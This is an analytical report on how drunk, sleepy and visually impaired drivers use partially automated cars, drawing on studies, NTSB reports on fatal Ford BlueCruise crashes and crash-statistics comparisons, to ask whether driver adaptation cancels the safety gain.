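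Research on manual driving gives reason to expect that drunk people will supervise an automated car poorly. Dong and colleagues report that drunk drivers react more slowly to hazards and road signs, and tend to underestimate how drunk they are. In one experiment, sober drivers slowed down when given a second task, but drunk drivers did not. Binge drinkers felt less sedated and more confident about driving than other people given the same dose of alcohol. A supervisor has to judge when the car needs help, and someone who overrates their own abilities may take over too late.

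Volvo researchers have since tested drunk people in a real Level 2 car. In *The influence of alcohol and automation on drivers' visual behavior*, Tivesten, Broo and Ljung Aust (2023) analysed data from 26 Volvo employees who drove round a test track at 50 km/h, first sober and then at a blood alcohol concentration of about 0.1%. Ten drove manually, eight used Pilot Assist, and eight used a version without hands-on-wheel reminders, which simulated a car that drives itself. On each drive, they had to tune the radio, dial their own phone number and set the heater.

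| | Sober | Drunk |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of time looking at the road, driving manually with no task | 73% | 84% |
| Drivers who looked at the road more than 92% of that time | 0 of 26 | 7 of 26 |
| Drivers who looked away for over 4 seconds during a task, manual or Pilot Assist | 1 of 17 | 12 of 17 |

Alcohol had opposite effects on where drivers looked, depending on whether they had a task to do. With no task, drunk drivers stared at the road and made fewer than half as many glances elsewhere, so they probably checked their mirrors and surroundings less. With a task, they looked away from the road for much longer at a time. At 70 mph, a car travels about 125 metres during a four-second glance away.

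Pilot Assist changed drivers' glances much less than alcohol did. But in the simulated self-driving car, drivers looked away for far longer even when sober. One driver's longest glance away while dialling the phone number lasted 9 seconds sober and 73 seconds drunk.

Everyone drove sober first, so practice should have made the tasks easier on the drunk drive. The order of the drives is therefore an unlikely explanation for the longer glances, although people may have grown more relaxed about the track. The experiment included no hazards or failures, so it didn't test whether drunk drivers would have caught a mistake by the car.

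### Sleepy drivers and the take-over request

Sleepy people seem able to respond quickly to a take-over request, at least in simple situations. Weinbeer, Baur and colleagues, in *Highly automated driving*, tested 31 Audi employees on a German motorway. An investigator drove from the right-hand seat, hidden by a curtain, while the participant sat on the left with a dummy steering wheel and pedals. The participants had avoided caffeine for five hours and listened to relaxing music. Two observers in the back rated their drowsiness, mainly from their eyes and movements.

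Of the 30 people the observers could rate, 19 became extremely drowsy, meaning they dozed or closed their eyes for four seconds or more. This took 42 minutes on average. When the car signalled them to take over, brake lights appeared on small screens on the dashboard, and the participants had to steer left with the dummy wheel. Nine people did this at all three levels of drowsiness. Their hands reached the wheel in an average of 1.74 seconds when alert and 1.49 seconds when drowsy or extremely drowsy, but the difference was not statistically significant.

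Nine people are too few to rule out a delay. Weinbeer and colleagues also could not measure how well anyone would have steered, because the controls were dummies. The night-drive experiment by Kreuzmair and colleagues had even fewer take-overs at its sleepiest stage, so it does not settle the matter either.

In *From partial and high automation to manual driving*, Naujoks, Höfling and colleagues (2018) had 64 people spend one or two hours in a simulator with partial or high automation, and found that the longer drive made no difference to take-overs. But the participants had their own phones and used them readily, which may have kept them awake. The length of a drive is also a poor measure of sleepiness.

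A takeover request may rouse a dozing driver enough to grab the wheel, but a Level 2 car can fail without issuing one. At 130 km/h, the top speed in the motorway study, a car travels about 144 metres if the driver's eyes close for four seconds. The reaction times above don't show whether that driver would notice a lane closure the car had missed.

### Does automation make people more willing to drive impaired?

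Researchers at Curtin University asked 1,334 Australian adults how self-driving cars might affect their drinking. According to CarAdvice's *One third of Australians say driverless cars will make them drink more*, 49% said they would be likely to use such a car after drinking, and 37% said they would be likely to drink more if they were going to use one. Younger people and more frequent drinkers were more likely to give these answers.

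The survey, published in 2020, asked about fully self-driving cars, which need no supervision. Going home drunk in one would be like taking a taxi, and the researchers expected these cars to reduce drink-driving. The 49% figure therefore does not measure willingness to supervise a Level 2 car while drunk. It would apply to Level 2 only if people believed their own car needed no supervision, as names like Autopilot may encourage them to.

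The answers were also predictions by people with little or no experience of such cars. Simone Pettigrew, one of the researchers, said more research was needed to find out whether people's drinking changed as they expected.

Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios's interviews with Australian drivers provide some evidence of real behaviour. They report that several people used adaptive cruise control when they were too tired to drive safely, and justified this by saying that the car would "take over" or "keep them safe". One switched it on when tired because "it will probably react a bit faster than I will". The same driver had once stopped at traffic lights with no memory of doing so, and at other times had braked hurriedly after realising that the car would not stop for a red light. Adaptive cruise control also does not steer, so it would not keep a sleeping driver in lane.

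Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios suggest that these systems may enable people to drive when they themselves consider it unsafe. But this driver also admitted that they had to make the trip and would probably drive anyway. That is better evidence that someone used automation to cope with driving tired than that automation led them to do it. To show that automation caused extra journeys, the researchers would have needed to find out what people would have done without it. The admissions were also about tiredness, and people may decide differently about alcohol, which carries a clearer legal penalty and more social disapproval.

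Videos of sleeping Tesla drivers, like those behind the congressman's questions to NHTSA, show that some drivers fall asleep while the car is moving, but not whether they set out tired because they trusted the automation. Some may have become drowsy because they had so little to do. A crash like the fatal one in Philadelphia, which involved a drunk driver using BlueCruise, also cannot show whether the driver would have stayed off the road without the system.

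Many people drive impaired without automation, even though they know it is dangerous. In a survey by the research foundation of AAA, the American motoring organisation, 93% of people called driving after drinking very or extremely dangerous, yet 7% had done it in the past 30 days (AAA, 2025). A similar survey could help test whether automation increases impaired driving if it followed people before and after they bought a Level 2 car and compared them with buyers of similar cars without automation. Until then, the claim that automation increases impaired driving rests on a plausible motive, a survey about a different kind of car and a few admissions.

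### When extra trips cancel the protection

There is good reason to think automation could protect impaired drivers. Alcohol makes people weave, and Tivesten and colleagues cite a review that found that variation in lane position is the most sensitive measure of alcohol's effects on driving. A Level 2 car takes over the steering, so it may prevent some crashes caused by drunk drivers leaving their lane. It may also keep a sleeping driver in lane until an alarm wakes them or the car stops.

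Automation offers less protection against an obstacle that the car does not recognise, because a drunk driver is less likely than a sober one to correct the car's mistake. Measuring the overall effect would be difficult. Police test drivers after a crash, but drunk drivers who get home safely mostly go uncounted. Drunk drivers may also use automation mainly on motorways, which would distort a simple comparison.

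Even if automation makes each impaired trip safer, it could increase the total harm by encouraging more of them. Suppose it cuts the risk of an impaired trip by 30%. Then 100 such trips carry the risk that 70 did before, and each extra trip adds 0.7. The gain disappears after 30 ÷ 0.7, or about 43, extra trips. In general, if automation cuts the risk by a fraction *r*, the number of extra trips per 100 that cancels the gain is

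100 × *r* ÷ (1 − *r*).

| Cut in risk per impaired trip | Extra trips per 100 that cancel the gain |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 30% | 43 |
| 50% | 100 |
| 80% | 400 |

If the share of people who drive after drinking in a given month rose from 7% to 10%, an increase of about 43%, that would be enough to cancel a 30% cut in risk, assuming each of them made the same number of trips. These percentages are invented because nobody has established the real figure. The calculation is mainly useful for showing how large a change in behaviour would matter.

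The calculation also assumes that drivers use the automation on all 100 of the original trips. If they use it on only 40, it saves the equivalent of 12 trips, and about 17 extra trips cancel the gain. But people who drive only because they have the automation may have drunk less than those who would have driven anyway. Their trips would then be less dangerous, and it would take more of them to cancel the gain.

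Drivers could also cancel the safety benefit without making extra trips. If people drank more because the car would help them get home, and that raised the risk of each trip by 43%, the total risk would return to its original level.

### Drivers with poor sight or limited movement

Some people use Level 2 systems to compensate for a lasting impairment. Carolyn McBride, a 72-year-old Tesla owner who has trouble seeing at night, told the New York Times in September 2026 that the car had prevented a collision with a pedestrian, according to Carscoops. Tesla reposted a testimonial from a man with cerebral palsy who said that Full Self-Driving let him go wherever and whenever he wanted. The company called the system "a guardian angel for you, and others on the road".

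The gain in mobility could be large. A person who stops driving may lose the ability to work, shop or see friends without help, particularly where there are few buses or taxis. The break-even calculation is less useful here because it counts an extra trip only as added risk and leaves out the benefit. An extra drunk trip has little value if the driver could have taken a taxi, but an extra trip by a disabled person may be exactly the kind of benefit the technology can offer.

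The safety objection is that a Level 2 system needs a capable supervisor. Carscoops points out that these systems are not designed to compensate for impairment. Guy Mangiamele of AMCI Testing, which evaluates cars, praised Tesla's progress but said that after perhaps 500 or 1,000 miles the system will get something wrong. If McBride cannot see a pedestrian in the dark, McBride cannot tell that the car has missed one. The car did detect one pedestrian, which shows the benefit of a second pair of eyes, but one success is little evidence of how often both driver and car will miss someone.

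Poor sight and limited movement therefore raise different problems. Someone with weak legs but good eyesight may be able to watch the road, understand it and predict what the car will do. They have difficulty acting quickly enough, which hand controls or other adaptations may solve. Someone with poor night vision lacks the information needed to supervise at all, and quick reactions will not make up for that.

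The effect on safety also depends on what the driver would do without the automation. If a person with failing eyesight is going to drive at night regardless, the automation may well make the trip safer. If it leads them to resume night driving after they had sensibly given it up, it exposes other people to a new risk. Unlike drunkenness, these impairments last, so a doctor or licensing authority can assess them in advance. A road test in the person's own car could check whether they can take control when the automation is wrong.

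It is also uncertain whether this counts as behavioural adaptation, because such use is harder to call unintended when Tesla promotes a disabled driver's account of greater freedom.

### Who is legally the driver

At Level 2, the person in the driver's seat is legally the driver, even if the car does all the steering. The ordinary laws on drink-driving, licences and eyesight apply in full. Courts can hold the manufacturer liable for a crash as well as the driver, so Carscoops goes too far in saying that liability rests solely on the driver. In 2025 a Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot.

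The law on Level 3 systems varies between countries, and a person who is not responsible for how the car drives may still have to be fit to drive. German law treats the person who activates the system as the driver even while the car is driving itself. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead calls this person the "user-in-charge" and generally protects them from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but it does not make it lawful for them to be drunk.

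A Level 3 car needs a driver who can take over when it issues a request. A driver can put down a book when the request comes but cannot sober up in ten seconds. A drunk person can safely travel as a passenger only if the car can finish the journey or stop safely without them, as a Level 4 car can.

### The US requirement to detect impairment

In Section 24220 of the 2021 Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, the US Congress told NHTSA to write a rule requiring technology in new passenger cars that prevents drunk and impaired driving. The *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) from the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) explains that the technology must be "passive", meaning that it works without the driver having to do anything, so a device that the driver must blow into would not qualify.

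NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024) began the process in January 2024 by requesting the information needed to write a standard. The agency missed its deadline later that year and has no timeline for a final rule, according to CBT News' *Controversial kill switch mandate lives on*. The law allows an extension if a standard cannot meet the usual legal requirements for vehicle safety rules, but NHTSA must then explain the delay to Congress every year.

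Opponents call the technology a "kill switch". In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against cutting off money for the rule, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Pushes Car Kill Switch Plan That Could Stop You From Driving* (2026). CBT News says that a separate bill to repeal the requirement is still in committee. NHTSA had still not issued a regulation in late October, according to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), an opinion column critical of the requirement. The law remains in force, but carmakers have no standard to meet. In AAA's survey, 67% of people supported requiring all new cars to have technology that prevents alcohol-impaired driving.

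MADD says the technology already exists, whereas CBT News says nothing on sale meets the law's standard. Both could be right, since a working prototype may not be accurate enough to fit to every new car. Fix reports NHTSA's warning that even a 99.9% accurate system could make millions of mistakes a year. A system that wrongly flagged one sober trip in 1,000 would flag a sober driver who made 1,000 trips a year about once a year.

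The mistakes might also affect the same drivers on every trip. Weinbeer and colleagues had to exclude one participant whose eyes were always so narrow that the observers could not judge drowsiness, and Tivesten and colleagues excluded two drivers who wore sunglasses. A camera could have similar trouble seeing some drivers' eyes.

Automation makes impairment harder to detect. Weaving is a useful sign of drunkenness when a person is steering, but it disappears when the car steers. Tivesten and colleagues suggest looking for very long glances away from the road and for unusually fixed staring. These signs depend on whether the driver is doing a secondary task, so the system would need to detect that too. Long glances are little help at Level 3, where a sober driver may look away for minutes. The researchers also suggest that the car could issue a request and assess the driver's response. Sensors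 that detect alcohol in the cabin air would avoid these problems, but would miss sleepiness, illness and most drugs.

The car must also respond sensibly once it has detected impairment. Before the trip starts, it can prevent the person from driving, although a false alarm could then strand someone in an emergency. On the motorway, switching off the automation would force a drunk driver to steer. It would be safer for the car to keep steering while it slows down and stops, preferably out of the way of traffic.

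## How the factors combine in crashes, and whether they cancel the safety gain

In February and March 2024, two 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph, and three people died. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in its hands-free mode. Neither the drivers nor their cars braked or steered away. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs both crashes, largely from the cars' records.

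The cars' driver-assistance systems had limits that few drivers would have known about. Above 65 mph, adaptive cruise control did not slow for a vehicle that the sensors had never registered as moving, and the owner's manual did not mention this speed limit. Ford told investigators that it chose the limit because the car might otherwise mistake a bridge or road sign for a stopped vehicle and brake suddenly in traffic. Automatic emergency braking worked at any speed above 3 mph, but only if the combined camera and radar data indicated a hazard with high confidence. Ford said it would not expect such systems to reach that confidence for a stopped vehicle at night and at motorway speed. Avoiding the stopped car in both crashes therefore depended almost entirely on the driver.

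### San Antonio: a driver looking at the screen

At 9:48 pm on 24 February, the first driver was heading for Houston at 74.7 mph on a straight, lit motorway with a 70 mph limit. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the middle lane. Investigators could not establish why, but its driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level about four times the legal limit. A motorist further ahead had already changed lanes to avoid the Honda.

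The Honda would have been visible from about 1,300 feet away, or 12 seconds before impact. BlueCruise issued attention reminders 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each after the driver had looked away for at least five continuous seconds. The driver was therefore looking elsewhere when the Honda came into view and for about four seconds afterwards.

In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After these glances, the driver looked at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds respectively. Together with the reminders, this means the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

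The monitoring system nevertheless classed the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds. Its five-second timer restarted whenever the driver looked ahead for 0.2 seconds, so a driver could look away for 4.8 of every 5 seconds without getting a reminder. Such short glances are a poor way to find an unexpected hazard. NTSB cites a laboratory study in which only 1% of road scenes contained a hazard, and people who saw the scenes briefly missed obvious hazards 57% of the time.

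Euro NCAP's tests for its top ratings are stricter. They require a warning when glances away add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period, and the driver must look ahead for two seconds to reset the count. That rule would have triggered a warning for this driver, but it might not have prevented the crash, because the driver had already looked away again after each of two reminders.

### Philadelphia: alcohol, speed and a probable phone

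At 3:16 am on 3 March, the second driver was travelling at 72.4 mph through motorway roadworks with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The drivers of both stopped cars died, one while standing on the road and the other while getting out of the car.

A hospital test three and a half hours later found alcohol in the Ford driver's blood. Working backwards, the NTSB estimated a concentration of 0.14% to 0.19% at the time of the crash, about twice the legal limit. Another test found cannabis, but nobody had documented when the sample was taken, so the result is weak evidence of the driver's state at the wheel.

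The driver received one attention reminder, 26 seconds before impact. For the last five seconds, the system recorded with high confidence that the driver was looking at the road. But a monitoring camera photograph taken two seconds before impact shows a dark object that looks like a phone in the driver's left hand, at the top of the steering wheel.

Investigators then sat another person with a phone in the same position in the same model of car. Whenever this person looked at the phone, the system recorded a look at the road. The driver could therefore have read a phone without triggering a reminder, but the test does not show whether they did. The driver's phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, and investigators could not examine the phone for other activity.

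Speed reduced the time available to react. Because of the shape of the road, the Elantra might have been visible from only 524 feet away. That gave the driver about 5 seconds at 71 mph, compared with 7.9 seconds at the speed limit. Another car had just swerved round the Elantra and may have hidden it for part of that time. The Ford's sensors registered the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, with the lowest possible confidence. The system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help.

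| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Looking away from the road | Recorded, for about 4 of the last 5 seconds | Recorded before the reminder, inferred for the last 5 seconds |
| Secondary task | Recorded glances at the screen; the driver mentioned following directions to a charging station | Phone use, inferred mainly from one photograph |
| Impairment | No signs in a police check at the scene | Alcohol measured later, level at the time estimated |
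| Speed | Recorded, 5 mph over the limit | Recorded, 27 mph over the limit |
| Overreliance | Inferred | Inferred |

In the Philadelphia crash, these factors all affected the same few seconds. Speed shortened the time available, alcohol probably lengthened the time the driver needed to react, and using a phone would have taken up some of the time available. Removing any one of them might have prevented the crash, so it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the cause.

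### Ford's reply and the Board's recommendations

Ford pointed out that one of the two drivers was drunk and said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration", according to Shepardson's Reuters report on the Board's hearing. Drunkenness does not explain the San Antonio crash. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said both crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version of BlueCruise. At the time, NHTSA had three open investigations into BlueCruise.

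Besides the changes to driver monitoring, NTSB asked Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on, since drivers could switch the braking off. It also asked Ford to make better use of an optional feature that reads speed limits and adjusts the cruising speed. The feature let drivers choose a speed up to 20 mph over the limit. The Philadelphia car was exceeding the limit by more than that, so investigators inferred that the feature was off. Even if it had been on, it could have allowed 65 mph in the roadworks.

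NTSB wants the US Department of Transportation to issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds. BlueCruise's hands-on mode worked at up to 113 mph. NTSB also wants NHTSA to require that cars record what the automation was doing and notify the manufacturer of serious crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from NTSB. In San Antonio, the module that should have stored the sensor data and forward camera images saved nothing about the crash.

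Better emergency braking would help whether or not the driver was watching. From September 2029, a US rule will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. At higher speeds, up to about 90 mph, they must at least start to brake. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. That would reduce the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

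### Would these drivers have crashed without automation?

The NTSB attributes both crashes partly to overreliance. The word fits the drivers' behaviour, since both let the car handle a stopped vehicle, which it could not do. But overreliance risks being as circular an explanation as "lost situation awareness" if the only evidence that a driver trusted the car too much is that the driver was not watching the road.

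Whether automation contributed to a crash depends on whether the same driver would have crashed without it. In San Antonio, automation probably made a difference. Few people steering by hand at 75 mph would look away for more than five seconds twice within half a minute, because the car would start to drift. The driver's last few glances at the screen are weaker evidence, because none exceeded the two-second limit that NHTSA recommends for screen design, and someone looking for a charging station might have made them in any car. Without automation, the driver might still have hit the Honda, but would have had a better chance of noticing it earlier.

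One could check this by comparing how the same driver used the screen when steering by hand, but the car's monitoring module stores glances only when BlueCruise is on.

The case for overreliance is weaker in the Philadelphia crash. Nearly two minutes before impact, with BlueCruise not yet on, the car was already travelling at 77 mph, so automation did not start the speeding. The driver's eyes were off the road then too, though perhaps only to find the controls. The driver switched on hands-free mode 86 seconds before impact and had already been drinking by then.

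Without BlueCruise, having to steer round the bend might have kept this driver's eyes on the road, but a drunk driver might also have drifted into the barrier. NTSB could not find out how familiar the driver was with BlueCruise, yet later in its report it stated that lack of familiarity was not a factor. If the object was a phone, "misuse" is a safer description than "overreliance", because it does not depend on what the driver believed about the car.

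### Katy: a driver who overrode the system

A crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 shows why knowing that the automation was on is not enough to explain what happened. A Tesla Model 3 left a residential street at more than 70 mph, where the limit was 30 mph, and went through the wall of a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The street ended at a junction where the car should have turned right. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026).

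A Tesla vice-president had already given the same account and added that the pedal was still pressed after the crash. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also cites a police report that the driver was not drunk. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July, according to Covering Katy.

The Ford drivers failed to act when they needed to, whereas the driver in Katy sped the car up by pressing the accelerator, so on present evidence overreliance is a poor explanation for the Katy crash. The pedal data do not show why the driver pressed the accelerator. It might have been deliberate, or the driver might have meant to brake. People might confuse the pedals more easily when their feet have been idle, but nothing published so far shows that this happened in Katy. NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

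The crash also illustrates a problem with how crashes are counted. Manufacturers must report serious crashes to NHTSA if a Level 2 system was in use at any point in the preceding 30 seconds. Statistics on partial automation can therefore include a crash even if the driver had overridden the system.

### Do people use up the safety they gain?

Crash investigations cannot show how many crashes automation prevented, because they cover only crashes that happened. Automation could have contributed to the Ford crashes and still make driving safer overall, unless changes in drivers' behaviour cancel its benefit.

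The Canadian psychologist Gerald Wilde made the strongest claim of this kind in 1982, in his theory of risk homeostasis. He argued that people regulate risk as a thermostat regulates temperature. Each person has a target level of risk, which depends on what they expect to gain or lose from being daring or careful, and they adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches this target. If a car feels safer, its driver will go faster or pay less attention until the risk feels the same as before. In the long run, the accident rate would fall only if people came to want less risk, for example because their employer rewarded crash-free driving.

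One objection is that drivers cannot perceive risk accurately enough to hold it steady. After a faultless year with automation, as in the earlier example, a driver may be unable to tell a fairly dangerous system from one that is a hundred times safer.

The history of road safety is also hard for the theory to explain. In many rich countries, deaths per mile have fallen greatly as cars and roads improved. Wilde answered that the theory concerns accidents per person or per hour, because people with safer cars may travel further. But deaths per person have also fallen since about 1970. A defender can say that people's target risk must have fallen too, but that answer would fit any result unless someone can measure the target separately. Leonard Evans, a researcher at General Motors, argued in 1986 that the accident data refuted the theory.

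A weaker claim is that drivers offset part of the safety gain by changing their behaviour. Suppose a system would cut crashes by 20% if everyone drove as before, but the actual cut is 12%. Drivers have offset 40% of the benefit. The offset could also exceed 100%, in which case the system would increase crashes.

Partial offset is more plausible, but it is hard to measure because researchers rarely know what the full benefit would have been. If a system prevents fewer crashes than engineers predicted, drivers may have become careless, or the sensors may work less well in rain than they did on a test track. Researchers can attribute the shortfall to drivers only if they also have evidence that drivers changed their behaviour.

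Behavioural adaptation probably offsets more of the safety gain in some systems than in others. The offset is likely to be smaller for emergency braking, which drivers seldom notice, than for automated steering.

### When disengagement cancels the benefit

An invented example shows how much disengagement it would take. Suppose that an attentive driver using a Level 2 system has 0.8 times the crash risk of normal manual driving, and a disengaged driver has twice the normal risk. If the driver is disengaged for a share *p* of the time, the average risk is

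0.8 × (1 − *p*) + 2 × *p* = 0.8 + 1.2*p*.

This equals 1, the normal risk, when *p* is one sixth, so ten minutes of disengagement in every hour would cancel the whole benefit. The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Risk when attentive | Risk when disengaged | Share of disengaged driving that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 33% |

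Real drivers could be on either side of the break-even point. With automation on, the owners in the Virginia Tech study spent about 11% of their time looking at things unrelated to driving. If that counts as disengagement, the first row's assumptions give a risk of 0.93, so the car is still safer than normal. One group in the Volvo trial spent more than 30% of its automated driving time on secondary tasks, which would give a risk of at least 1.16. But for much of that time they were only holding a phone, so the real risk was probably lower.

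The example also assumes that drivers are as likely to disengage on a dangerous stretch as on a safe one. Suppose instead that they disengage only on stretches with half the normal risk per mile of the rest. The one sixth of the distance they drive disengaged then carries only one eleventh of the normal risk, and the overall risk is 0.91. Drivers who disengage only where the risk is lower can therefore keep some of the benefit. But they can misjudge where that is, as the San Antonio crash happened on a straight, lit and almost empty road.

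### What insurance and crash records show

Many studies of Level 2 systems measure attention and infer the effect on safety. Lennox, Scully and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of Driver Assistance Technology*, contrast these with more recent research on crashes. Crash studies can show the net effect on safety, including any adaptation by drivers, but only if they compare similar cars, drivers and roads.

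IIHS (2024) describes two such studies of BMWs from 2013 to 2017 and Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019. In the first, its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, analysed insurance claims. Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles. Adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, did not reduce claims further. BMW's Level 2 system also brought no statistically significant reduction beyond that from the other features.

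Those claims could have hidden a benefit, because they covered every kind of road and did not show whether the automation was on. If drivers use a system for a third of their miles and it cuts crashes by 20% on those miles, their total crashes fall by less than 7%. The reduction is even smaller if they use the system mainly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile.

Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore looked at police records from 17 states for the types of crash that Level 2 might prevent. At first, automation appeared to help. Rogues with emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance features, while those with ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer, as well as 44% fewer crashes that involved leaving the lane.

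But the apparent benefit was just as large on slower roads, where people seldom use ProPILOT Assist. Below 37 mph, its steering works only when the car is following another vehicle. Something else about the cars or their owners was probably responsible. For example, the Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights, and the difference in crashes was greatest in the dark. For the BMWs, Cicchino found no significant effect on lane-departure crashes on any type of road. *Convenience or safety system?*, which reports these results, concludes there is "no convincing evidence" that partial automation prevents crashes.

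This does not show that adaptation cancelled a benefit. Level 2 may have added no benefit beyond that of emergency braking, or it may have prevented some crashes while driver disengagement caused others. The records contain no data on attention, so they cannot be used to tell which happened. The cars are also old, and newer systems may drive better but may also give drivers more reason to look away.

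More recent studies mostly look at individual features. CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) describes research by General Motors and the University of Michigan on the company's 2020 to 2024 models. Cars with lane keeping assistance were 14% less likely to be in an injury crash, and cars with automatic emergency braking were 57% less likely. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports that the largest package of features on Mazdas was associated with 39% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, compared with 13% for emergency braking alone. An alert for tired or distracted drivers added no measurable benefit, perhaps because it became active only after about 20 minutes at higher speeds.

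These large reductions are further evidence that behavioural adaptation does not cancel the whole safety gain, at least for features that act mainly in emergencies. They provide much less evidence about systems that drive continuously.

The best evidence on the other side comes from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, which reports a significant reduction in relevant injury crashes for cars with lane centring, the steering half of a Level 2 system, and for cars with emergency braking. The study combined police reports with manufacturers' records of each car's equipment. These records do not show whether the driver was using the system, so better headlights or more careful owners could produce a similar result, as they may have for the Rogues.

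### Comparisons that flatter or condemn the system

Tesla publishes the average distance between crashes with and without Autopilot. For the second quarter of 2025, Electrek (2025) reports 6.69 million miles with Autopilot, 0.96 million for Teslas without it, and 0.70 million for the average American car. Tesla uses the last figure to claim that its cars are ten times safer, which Electrek calls "highly misleading".

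Drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which can make it look safer even if it has no effect. Suppose that every car, automated or not, crashes once per 5 million miles on motorways and once per million miles elsewhere. If 95% of automated miles but only 20% of manual miles are on motorways, the automated cars will average about 4.2 million miles between crashes and the manual ones about 1.2 million, which would make automation look three and a half times safer.

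The average American car is also older than the average Tesla and has less safety equipment. Koopman argues in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the useful comparisons are with similar new cars, or with the same car when the system is off. Even these comparisons can be skewed if drivers turn the system off when conditions get difficult.

Tesla's figures for driving without Autopilot raise another doubt. The distance between crashes rose from 0.96 million miles in the first quarter of 2024 to 1.45 million in the second, but fell from 1.51 million to 0.96 million over the same quarters of 2025. Neither the season nor a steady change in the cars would explain both the rise and the fall.

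Insurance discounts have a similar weakness as evidence of safety. Notebookcheck's *Tesla insurance gets 50% cheaper when FSD is driving* reports a discount for miles driven with Full Self-Driving. An insurer could afford this discount if those miles were on safer roads, even if the system itself did not make driving safer.

Counts of reported crashes can mislead in the opposite direction. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla accounted for 2,439 of the Level 2 crashes reported to NHTSA, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35. But Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, which is how it learned of 83% of the crashes it reported. Ford's system was not designed to detect such crashes, so Ford probably missed some. The counts also don't include how far people drove with each system, so they don't give a crash rate.

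Researchers can more easily make a fair comparison for cars that drive themselves unsupervised, because no driver can switch the automation off when traffic becomes difficult. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* compares about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places over the same period, and gives a crash rate 68% lower for the driverless cars. For Level 2, researchers would need crash and mileage data with the system on and off, on the same kinds of road and preferably for the same drivers. To find out whether adaptation had reduced the benefit, they would also need to know where those drivers were looking.
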